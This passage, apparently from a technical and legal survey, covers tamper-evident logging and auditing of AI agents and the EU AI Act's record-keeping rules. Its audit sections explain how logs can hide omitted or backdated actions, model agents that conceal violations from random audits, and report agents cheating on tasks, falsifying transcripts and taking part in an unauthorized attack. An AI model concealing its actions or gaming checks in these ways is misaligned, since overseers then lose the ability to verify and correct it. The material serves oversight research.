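Figuera writes that services in 2026 have no reason to issue Sello receipts. B pays for the processing and takes on the risk that A will use the receipt against it. B gains little evidence in return, since a receipt signed only by B does not prove that A agreed to anything. Bilateral signing is more attractive to B because B receives A's signature in exchange.

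For purchases, tying receipts to payment is probably the most practical proposal. A could refuse to pay an invoice until it finds B's receipt in the log, so B would lose money by not issuing one. A large buyer can write this into its contracts without waiting for anyone else. This wouldn't work for free services, such as the public websites that OpenAI's agents visited, because there is no payment to withhold.

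A legal duty could also cover those services, but a legislator or regulator would first have to choose a receipt format. Higher prices would depend on customers valuing receipts enough to pay for them, and Figuera expects that demand to grow slowly.

### Agent Flight Recorder and its blockchain anchors

Agent Flight Recorder needs no cooperation from the service. The operator keeps the log, as in Sharif's format, but regularly publishes a hash of it on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built the prototype in about 1,500 lines of Python.

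Each record covers an action from the agent's proposal through the rules that the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the sources the agent read, the software version and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder encrypts this content, stores it separately and puts its hash in a chained log. It groups the log into batches, normally of 100 events, and builds a Merkle tree for each. The root of batch $t$, written $M_t$, then goes into a second chain:

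$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

The recorder sends $R_t$ and a hash of $R_{t-1}$ to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that stores them with the batch number, the sender's account and the time. If A deleted a whole batch, the contract's entry for the next batch would still contain the hash of a value that A could no longer produce. If the same account later submits a different value for a batch, the earlier value counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

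To show the regulator one order, A discloses that event's key and inclusion proof. The regulator can't use this key to read other events. But all the event keys in a batch come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

The tamper tests used a log of 10,000 events. The researchers made each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two.

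| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 9 of 10 found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed the changes to the last event, since no later event contained its hash. The Merkle batches caught them because the recorder had already stored a hash for every event in the finished batch. The verifier raised no false alarms.

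The second version of the log is the test closest to what A and B did in June. A separate recorder wrote an alternative history with consistent hashes, and only the anchors exposed it. The other three tests were easier, because the researchers changed the log without rebuilding the tree. The log also ended at the end of a batch, so none of the tests changed an event that was still waiting for its anchor. In an unfinished batch, an operator who recomputed the chain would leave no trace.

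The protection added about 27 microseconds per event, raising the total from 20.3 microseconds for plain logging to about 48. The paper's summary mistakenly gives that total as the added delay. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. At the end of each batch, the recorder paused for about 30 milliseconds to build the tree and sign the blockchain transaction, not counting network time. The main workload was synthetic. In a check with 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs, the recorder took about 14 microseconds longer than plain logging.

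To estimate the cost, the researchers sent 100 anchors to a test network, measured the computing work each required and multiplied it by assumed fees. An anchor would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum's main network and about a fifth of a cent on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. The table applies these prices to 100,000 events at one event per second, or a little over a day. The ten-minute row is calculated from the same prices.

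| Events per batch | Longest wait for an anchor | Ethereum's main network | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 600 | 10 minutes | About $1,150 | About $0.38 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Layer-2 prices give an operator little reason to wait ten minutes. But the recorder closes a batch after a set number of events, however long that takes. If A's agent places an order and then does nothing all night, the batch may stay unfinished until morning, and the record of the order can be changed until then. A time limit on each batch would fix this at almost no cost.

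The operator also controls when the recorder sends its anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the operator could delay anchors on purpose, and suggest that someone outside the firm monitor whether they arrive regularly. They also propose a deposit that the operator would lose if anyone proved fraud, which would give outsiders a reason to check. Neither measure would reveal an action that bypassed the recorder. To address bypassing, they suggest running the software that passes on tool calls inside secure hardware, which could prove to outsiders that the operator had not modified that software.

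## One claim about an agent's emails, tested against five sets of records

Agent Flight Recorder cannot anchor an action that bypassed it, and no ledger can protect an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao and colleagues prove that any log written only by the audited party has this limit. Their example is the invented firm mentioned earlier, whose agent reads the folder for one legal matter, summarizes it and emails documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email", and an auditor has to find out whether that was true in March 2026. Zhao and colleagues made up the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

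### Fixing the claim first

The auditor can't check the firm's claim as written, because it names no period, policy or records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. So the auditor and the firm have to agree on four things before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

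Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 requires a grant for every email with an attachment sent to an outside address. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and may approve several documents for one recipient at once. The claim then becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from March 1 to March 31 complied with P-7, version 3.

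This is narrower than the firm's original sentence, because the verdict would not change if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email and attached nothing.

The auditor has the three logs described earlier. The agent's own log is signed and hash-chained, although nobody outside the firm has a checkpoint. The authorization server's log lists every grant, and the mail gateway's log lists each delivery with a hash of each attachment. After comparing them, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

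- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent sent at least one email in breach of P-7. If the breach is a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

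### From the agent's settings to a fourth email

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's settings. These include an approval step but let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The settings show what the agent could do but not what it did in March, so the auditor can't tell from them whether the claim is true.

The logs for email tx-19, sent on March 4, agree. The agent's log names a grant, and the server's log shows that a user named Alvarez approved it at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and computed a matching hash. This email complied, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March before the claim is supported.

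Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to a press address. Its chat window recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but its log lists no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log contains no grant that covers it. These records contradict the claim, because P-7 requires a grant from the server and the confirmation came from the agent's own software. They don't show what Alvarez understood or intended.

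The agent's log also lists no grant for tx-31, but the storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour in which this email was sent. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. If the lost hour had come before tx-23, it might have contained a grant for that email too, since P-7 requires approval before sending but doesn't say how long before. The contradiction would then no longer hold. The numbering suggests that tx-31 was sent after tx-23, which would leave the verdict on tx-23 intact.

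In the last set of records, the agent's log contains three external emails with attachments. Every hash matches and every signature is valid. The gateway's log contains four such emails from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth.

| What may have happened | Does P-7 apply to the fourth email? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover | Yes | The gateway's record of which program connected |
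| The harness failed to write the entry | Yes | The same |
| Someone deleted the entry, then recomputed and re-signed the chain | Yes | A log head from before the deletion, held outside the firm |
| A person sent it from the agent's account | No | The gateway's record of which program connected |

The agent's log would verify in all four cases, so verifying it again can't rule any of them out. The auditor may suspect a breach, but the shared account doesn't prove that the agent sent the email, so the email remains undecidable. If the gateway had identified the agent's software as the sender, the missing grant would contradict the claim, as it did for tx-23.

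### Why two histories with the same records get the same verdict

Zhao and colleagues base their proof on a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action but never invents one. An independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside that party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The auditor applies a rule to the records, and the rule must never return "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

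Now suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log, which contains two emails, $a$ and $b$, both with valid grants. At least two histories fit that log. In one, the agent sent only $a$ and $b$. In the other, it also sent $c$ without a grant and left it out. The proof takes four steps:

1. The log is identical in both histories.
2. The rule uses nothing but the log, so it must return the same verdict for both.
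3. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent $c$, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.
4. The rule must therefore return "undecidable".

Adding a hash chain and a signature doesn't change this. The log would contain

$$h_1 = H(h_0 \parallel a) \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \parallel b) \qquad s = \text{Sign}(h_2)$$

and an outside party might hold $h_2$ as a checkpoint. None of these values depends on $c$, so they are the same in both histories. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because the harness numbers only what it writes. The checkpoint establishes integrity, meaning that nobody has since changed $a$ or $b$. It can't establish completeness, because $c$ was never part of the calculation.

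The same reasoning applies to a log of any length. In any history where the claim is true, the agent could also have sent one unapproved email that no independent writer recorded, and left it out of the log. The claim would then be false, but every signature, hash and checkpoint would be the same. As long as such an email is possible, any rule that returns "supported" can be wrong. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, since the proof doesn't involve breaking any. This is why the chain in the experiment by Dai and colleagues flagged none of 28 false records, while a ledger outside the harness exposed all 28.

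*Kepler* (2026), which describes a system for playing the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports an audit with the same limit. The researchers searched the saved records of 50 runs for six ways an agent could have corrupted its score, such as reading the game's source code or editing the ledger. All 50 runs passed, but the researchers acknowledge that their checks can't detect an event if the software kept no record of it.

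### One violation can still refute the claim

Contradicting the claim is easier because the auditor doesn't need to account for every email. For tx-23, the gateway's log and the agent's own entry show that the agent sent the email, and in the model these records are accurate. The server's log contains no grant for that email. Because the log is complete and the audited party can't alter it, no grant existed. The claim is therefore false in every history that fits the records, even if the auditor has lost the records of all other emails.

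This gives the firm a reason to leave entries out. The agent's entry for tx-23 helped refute the claim by linking the delivery to the agent. If the agent had omitted that entry, the auditor would have had a delivery from a shared account, and the verdict would have been undecidable, as it was for the fourth email.

### Checking the log against the gateway in both directions

The auditor found the fourth email by looking for each of the gateway's deliveries in the agent's log, which tests the log's completeness. Looking for each of the agent's entries in the gateway's log tests occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events happened. It could expose an email that the agent recorded but never sent. Financial auditors make the same distinction, and check a company's books against outside sources such as bank confirmations.

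Zhao and colleagues suggest a shared identifier for each email, so the auditor can match entries without guessing from times and addresses. They also recommend that the gateway check for a grant before delivery, which could have stopped tx-23 instead of documenting it.

The mail gateway records only what passes through it, so it would miss a document the agent uploaded to a file-sharing site. Its records could still support the March claim, which concerns only email. A claim that the firm logs every external action would need a record for each possible route, and the auditor would also have to establish that no other route existed.

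Also, the gateway is independent of the team that runs the agent, but not of the firm. If a client sued the firm over the leaked document, someone at the firm could delete the fourth delivery from the gateway's log. Both logs would then show three emails, and reconciling them would reveal no discrepancy.

The firm could also remove the contradiction by adding a back-dated grant for tx-23 to the server's log. Regular outside checkpoints of the server's and gateway's logs would expose either change if it came after the relevant checkpoint. They would not help if the firm had configured the gateway to skip certain emails from the start. In that case, the client would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail provider.

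### A counterparty as the second writer

Bilateral signing supplies such a record for some actions. When A orders 1,000 units from B, both firms have a signed copy, so an auditor with both firms' records can see if A left the order out of its own log. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft posted with the IETF, similarly has each participant generate its own audit records and makes independent third-party logging optional.

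B can vouch only for its own dealings with A, however. The table shows who could expose an omission from A's log.

| What A's agent does | Who else has a record | Could A omit it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from B in a signed exchange | B | Not if the auditor obtains B's records |
| Orders from C, which the auditor has never heard of | C | Yes, until something leads the auditor to C |
| Orders from B on a website that signs nothing | B, in an ordinary log | B can report the order, but A can claim B invented it |
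| Deletes a file on A's own server | Nobody | Yes |

The last row shows the same gap that Sello has for actions that reach no outside service. An auditor looking for C could start with A's bank statements, since a supplier normally expects payment.

The counterparty may also lack the most important record. In an example from Fortune (2026), a user tells an AI agent to search for a product but not to buy it. The agent still has a token that permits checkout, and the retailer accepts it. The retailer can prove the purchase, but the company that provides the agent holds the record of the instruction not to buy.

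Zhao and colleagues prove that a claim about approval can't be supported if the independent records don't show who approved what. So B's signature on an order for 1,000 units can't support A's claim that a manager approves every order above €10,000. If A's log is the only evidence of the approvals, the same proof applies, because B's record would be the same even if the manager had never approved the order. B could ask A to include an approval signed with the manager's key, but that would help only if A didn't control the key.

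### If the audited party invents an action

In the model, the audited party leaves actions out but never makes them up. This assumption sometimes fails for real records, such as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. The proof about omissions still works without it, because allowing invented entries only adds histories that fit the same log, which makes a claim harder to support.

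The refutation is more fragile. Suppose an employee used the agent's account to send tx-23 to the press, then added an entry to the agent's log to blame the agent. The gateway would show the same delivery, and the server would still have no grant. But the agent wouldn't have sent the email, so P-7 wouldn't apply. Once the auditor allows for invented entries, tx-23 is undecidable until the gateway's records identify the sender.

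For dealings between two firms, a countersignature can partly replace the assumption, because neither firm alone can invent an entry that needs the other's signature. The auditor then only has to assume that they didn't invent the record together, which is easier to believe when they have opposing interests. A countersignature doesn't protect A's entries about its own machines, because B can't check them. For example, if A logs that the agent ran a safety test before placing the order, B has no way of knowing whether it did.

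### How more audits can lead to better concealment

An undecidable verdict helps a dishonest party only if that party avoids a penalty as a result. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines how the prospect of an audit affects an agent that can alter the evidence. The paper presents an economic theory and doesn't measure how real agents behave. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated it in October as a working paper, without peer review.

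In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history or using a part of the system with less logging. The company that provides the agent commits in advance to random audits and sets the agent's training objective, including the size of any penalty. The agent knows the audit probability and weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty and the effort of hiding it.

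In a made-up example, the agent gains 10 points from a violation and loses 100 if an audit finds the evidence. It can give up 2 points to conceal enough to halve the chance that an audit finds anything.

| Chance of an audit | Expected points from an open violation | Expected points from a concealed violation | The agent's best choice | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 6.5 | Violate openly | 3% |
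| 5% | 5 | 5.5 | Violate and conceal | 2.5% |
| 20% | −10 | −2 | Follow the rules | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 3% to 5% makes concealment worthwhile, and the auditors then catch a smaller share of violations. Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents that still commit them to conceal more. A falling detection rate could therefore mean that agents have become better behaved or better at hiding violations.

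The audit rate needed to deter every violation depends on the agent's most profitable way to hide. In symbols, it is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_e \frac{G - c(e)}{q(e)}$$

where $G$ is the gain, $F$ the penalty, $c(e)$ the cost of concealment level $e$, and $q(e)$ the chance that an audit would still find the evidence. In the example, $p^*$ is 16%. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it would be only 1.6%. A provider can set a very large penalty in training, whereas a person can lose only so much money.

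Suppose the agent can give up 6 points to erase all the evidence. Then $q(e)$ is zero, so the agent keeps 4 points however often the auditors look and however large the penalty is. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent only if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the provider can make the penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

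Gans and Holden apply this to OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, and the grader gave credit only for a correct answer. The agents expected disqualification if caught, but that could take away no more than this credit, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than giving up. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden attribute the failure to the small penalty and to a grader that was fixed in advance and so worth the agents' effort to investigate. One of their remedies is to give an agent credit for stopping when it has no authorized way to finish.

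The theory leaves open whether an agent would respond to a penalty as intended. Gans and Holden note that a formal penalty may not change which action an agent prefers, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's computers. More encouragingly, Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 an AI reviewer would read its transcript reduced the number of tasks it cheated on from 22 to 8, out of the same 60 impossible tasks.

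### Should a missing record count as a violation?

Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing, as with tx-31. Gans and Holden's model suggests that it shouldn't always fall on the auditor. If a missing record has no consequences, an agent or firm that can easily erase evidence will gain by doing so.

In the example above, an agent that used 6 points to erase everything had 4 left. If it lost 100 points whenever an audit found a gap, erasing would lose it points on average at any audit rate above 4%. This penalty would treat the gap itself as evidence, so an honest firm whose server failed would receive it too. A penalty high enough to deter a serious violation might be far too harsh for a botched storage migration.

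The auditor could instead keep the verdict "undecidable" and charge the firm separately for losing the record, perhaps an amount set in advance by contract. The charge would have to exceed what the firm might gain by hiding a breach, or the firm could still profit from losing the record. It could be lower if the firm reported the loss before anyone asked for the record, since such a loss is harder to time around an investigation.

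*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) takes the stricter approach: when a random sample of a firm's private records is audited, a missing item counts as a failure. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain if the audit has a 10% chance of catching one bad item, and at least 19 times if the chance is 5%. If the firm could secretly repeat a 10% audit up to five times and submit only a favorable result, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain, so abandoned attempts must also count as failures.

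Neither approach works if nobody can see that a record is missing. A random sample of the agent's three logged emails could never include the fourth, so the auditor should sample from the gateway's list of deliveries and ask the firm for the matching grants.

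## The law on keeping, altering and erasing logs

A penalty for a missing record makes sense only if someone had a duty to keep that record. For AI systems in the EU, the duty comes mainly from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks each change to the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

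The Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A's purchasing agent almost certainly falls under neither annex, so the Act doesn't require A to log the agent's order for 1,000 units.

Suppose A also uses an agent to screen job applicants. A bought it from a software company, and the agent sends applicants' details to an outside background-check service. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the logging rules will apply. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and A is the deployer.

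### Who has to keep a log, and from when

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, through Article 16 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2, 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The same |
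| Article 26(6) | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The same |
| Article 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Unclear, as explained below |

Article 12 requires the system to be designed to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that let the provider and the deployer monitor how it works in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Those systems must record at least when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

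*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging technical events such as tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For A, this would mean also recording whether a recruiter actually reviewed the agent's rejections. Such a record would be useful evidence, but Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider could defend a narrower log.

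Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that a company controls. If the hiring agent runs on A's servers and sends nothing back to the software company, A must keep the log and the software company has nothing to keep. Neither has to give the other a copy. Article 25 requires the software company and its suppliers, such as the maker of the language model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply. That agreement could require signed copies of the model's responses.

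Six months is a short time to keep evidence. If the agent rejects an applicant on January 10, 2028, A could lawfully delete the log in July, but the applicant might not suspect discrimination until September. The plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla first asked for the crash data four years after the crash. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might know how the hiring agent was designed but have no record of what it did.

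These rules will also not apply to many systems at first. If a provider puts a system on the market before the start date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

### Does the Act require tamper-evident logs?

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention hash chains, signatures or a second writer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement might cover an intruder who edits a log, but A is not an unauthorized third party on its own servers.

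One could argue that a log A can secretly rewrite doesn't provide appropriate traceability. But the Act's wording doesn't seem to presume records that an independent party can check, because A could comply with Article 26 by keeping an ordinary text file for six months. *NovaFabric* does read the Act as presuming such records. It also surveyed the official documentation of eleven tools for tracing agents, as of June 2026. None of the tools made its stored records tamper-evident, so a company that buys a standard tool may well end up with an editable log and still comply.

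Technical standards could add stricter requirements. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding parts of the Act. Standards bodies are preparing two standards on logging.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on June 5 that the standard had just reached the final draft stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 14, 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

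The other standard, prEN 18229-1, was developed as a European standard from the start and covers logging in every sector. The drafting committee submitted it for comment on May 28, 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 30, 2027 as its publication date. If it is published then, providers will have about six months to apply it before the Annex III rules start. Parliament and the Council gave late standards as one reason for postponing those rules.

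The published summaries of the two standards don't mention hash chains, signatures or a second writer. The detailed clauses may require some of these, and those clauses can change before publication. Currently, neither the Act nor a finished standard requires A to keep a log that it can't rewrite.

### Altering a system after a serious incident

A serious incident under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination by the hiring agent could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. If A identifies such an incident, Article 26 requires it to inform the software company immediately, then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

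Under Article 73, the software company must report the incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It normally has at most 15 days from when it or A becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may first submit an incomplete report if necessary to meet the deadline. Article 73 doesn't require it to tell the applicant.

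The company must then investigate. During that investigation, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. For example, it could not retrain the hiring agent to test a theory about the discrimination and lose the version that rejected the applicant.

Article 73 protects only some of the evidence. It refers to altering "the AI system", and it is unclear whether a log stored on A's servers is part of that system. The restriction applies to investigations, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover a routine software update. The provider also only has to inform the authorities of the change, not wait for permission.

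A careful provider could hash the model's weights, its settings and the existing logs before changing anything, and include those hashes in its first report. The authorities would then have a reference from the first days of the investigation to check later copies against.

It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 seems to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published before the amendments, also gave August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which does not yet apply, so until December 2027 a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

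### Orders to preserve records, and fines

The amended Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a new power to order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. Such an order could stop routine deletion after an incident. The power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. It would cover the hiring agent if the software company had also developed the language model.

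A company that fails to keep the required logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum in each case is the lower of the two amounts.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, these limits come to €300 million and €100 million. Submitting a falsified log therefore carries a lower maximum fine than losing the log, which is a strange incentive. However, a company that overwrote the original has also failed to keep it, so it could face the higher fine if someone can prove the change.

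### When someone asks for erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when an organization no longer needs it. Suppose A's log is hash-chained and contains the rejected applicant's phone number, and in March 2028 she asks A to erase the number.

Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act allow data-protection law to set a different retention period. The GDPR exempts from erasure any data that EU or national law requires an organization to keep. The most natural reading is that A keeps what the log needs for six months and then erases it, unless A needs the data for a legal claim, which the GDPR also exempts. But the GDPR also limits organizations to the personal data they need, and A would struggle to justify keeping a phone number in an event log.

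The AI Act itself sometimes requires deletion. Police who use AI to identify a suspect in recorded footage must in most cases request authorization within 48 hours. If a judge or other authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it, but they must still document the search in the police file. A log for such a system must therefore let police delete the data while keeping evidence that the search took place.

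If A deleted the applicant's whole entry and recomputed the chain, an auditor with an earlier checkpoint would see the same mismatch that a forgery would cause.

### Why a hash of a phone number can still identify someone

A could store the phone number in a separate database and put only its hash in the log. After the request, A would delete the number from the database and leave the chain unchanged.

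But even after A has deleted the number, anyone with the log can recover it by guessing numbers and checking each one against the hash, as with the order quantity in the Agent Audit Trail format. If nine digits vary, there are a billion possible numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in one second.

Adding a random value to the number before hashing doesn't help if the log stores that value next to the hash, because an attacker can include it in every attempt. The value has to be secret:

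$$c = H(r \parallel m)$$

Here $m$ is the phone number, $r$ is a random 256-bit secret, and $c$ is the hash that goes into the log. A keeps $m$ and $r$ in the separate database. To prove which number it recorded, A reveals both, and anyone can recompute $c$. To erase the number, A destroys both, including any backup copies.

The log still verifies afterward, because $c$ hasn't changed. But to test even one phone number, an attacker must now try up to $2^{256}$ secrets, which would take about $10^{68}$ seconds at the same speed.

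Each entry needs its own secret. If A used one secret for the whole log, destroying it for one applicant would make every other entry impossible to check. At 32 bytes each, a million secrets take up 32 megabytes. A should also hash the applicant's contact details separately from the agent's reasons for rejecting her. A could then erase her phone number and keep the reasons in case of a lawsuit, if they don't identify her or A has a legal ground to keep them.

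Encryption has a similar effect, because destroying the key makes the data unreadable. But if encrypted receipts like Sello's all use the same key, A could not erase one this way without losing the rest.

### Attested redaction

In attested redaction, software removes sensitive content from a record and signs a statement that it did so. *NovaFabric* uses this for passwords and other credentials that may appear in an agent's records. The statement confirms the removal without revealing the secret, so A can give the rest of the record to an auditor.

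In a test with planted credentials, *NovaFabric* removed all 14 types and left all 9 harmless lookalikes in place. This test used a repaired set of rules and followed an earlier measurement that the researcher withdrew because of a defect in the test data. Personal data would probably be harder to find, because credentials often have a recognizable format, whereas an applicant's health problem mentioned in free text does not.

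*NovaFabric* acknowledges that someone with the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. For example, A could remove the agent's discriminatory reason for a rejection and attest that it had removed only a phone number.

The table compares four ways for A to handle the applicant's data.

| Method | Can someone with only the ledger test a guessed phone number? | Effect on the evidence |
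|---|---|---|
| Data kept elsewhere, with only a reference number in the ledger | No | A can change the data at any time without breaking the chain |
| Data kept elsewhere, with a plain hash in the ledger | Yes, in about a second | The hash reveals changes, and confirms a correct guess even after A deletes the data |
| Data kept elsewhere, with a secret-keyed hash in the ledger | No | The hash reveals changes until A destroys the secret, then proves only that an entry existed |
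| Redaction before hashing, with a signed statement | No, if the redaction is complete | Readers can check the rest of the record but must trust the signer about the missing part |

The secret-keyed hash seems the best choice for most agent logs, because it protects the evidence for as long as A is allowed to keep the data. Redaction before hashing suits passwords, which nobody will need as evidence.

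### The European guidance on blockchains

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national data-protection authorities, published *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* for consultation in April 2025. The guidelines advise organizations not to put personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles. A controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting it. If the system wasn't designed to allow erasure, the controller might have to delete the whole blockchain.

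The Board prefers storing the data off the chain and keeping only a proof on it. It still considers encrypted data to be personal data, and it considers a plain hash insufficient protection. It considers secret-keyed hashes and similar cryptographic commitments better, because once the controller has erased the original data and the secret, the proof left on the chain should no longer identify anyone.

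A private log on A's servers is easier to correct than a public blockchain, but the same advice helps once outsiders hold checkpoints. If the log contains only secret-keyed hashes of personal data, A can erase a phone number without changing any log head. The other fields also need care, because an entry with an exact time and the name of the recruiter on duty may identify the recruiter after A has erased everything about the applicant.

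Whether a hash counts as personal data can also depend on who has it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for one recipient but not another, depending on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the person. A witness that receives only log heads probably can't, but A can for as long as it keeps the secrets.

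### Two copies mean two erasures

Bilateral signing puts the same record in two places. If A and the background-check service both signed a record of the check on the applicant, both had to know $m$ and $r$ to compute the hash. The service can therefore still identify the applicant and prove what the record contained if A destroys its copies.

The GDPR requires A to tell the service about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The service then has to decide whether it must erase its copy too. It may have its own reason to keep the data, such as a dispute with A over a mistaken check. In that case the service has the full record and A has only a hash, so A cannot use its own copy to rebut the service's account of the check.

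The two firms could prepare for this with a contract that sets the retention period, requires each firm to pass on privacy requests within a few days, and has both sign an entry when they erase a record. That entry should identify the record by its number, not by the applicant's name. The second signature would also make erasure harder to abuse, because if A wanted to use a privacy request as an excuse to destroy an embarrassing record, the service would have to agree that the request covered it.

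Anyone else with the data would also have to erase it, such as a hosting company with backups or a regulator's expert who received a copy.

### Time stamps as evidence in European courts

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a court may not reject a time stamp as evidence merely because it is electronic. If the time stamp is a qualified one, issued by a provider that a national authority has approved and supervises, the court presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the data hasn't changed since it was stamped. Anyone who disputes this has to prove otherwise.

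If A obtained a qualified time stamp for its log head every evening, the presumption would cover that hash. An expert would still have to show the court how the log's entries produce that hash. The presumption would not cover whether the hiring agent's recorded reasons were its real ones, or whether A had left out an entry. An ordinary time-stamping service can provide the same technical proof, but A would have to convince the court that the service is reliable.

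Under a 2024 amendment to the regulation, courts similarly presume that the entries in a qualified electronic ledger are unchanged and in the correct order. Only approved providers can run such a ledger, so one that A and the background-check service kept themselves would not qualify, even if both signed every entry. They could still submit it as ordinary evidence.

### Lost evidence under US Rule 37(e)

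In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected.
- The information is lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it.
- Other evidence can't restore or replace it.

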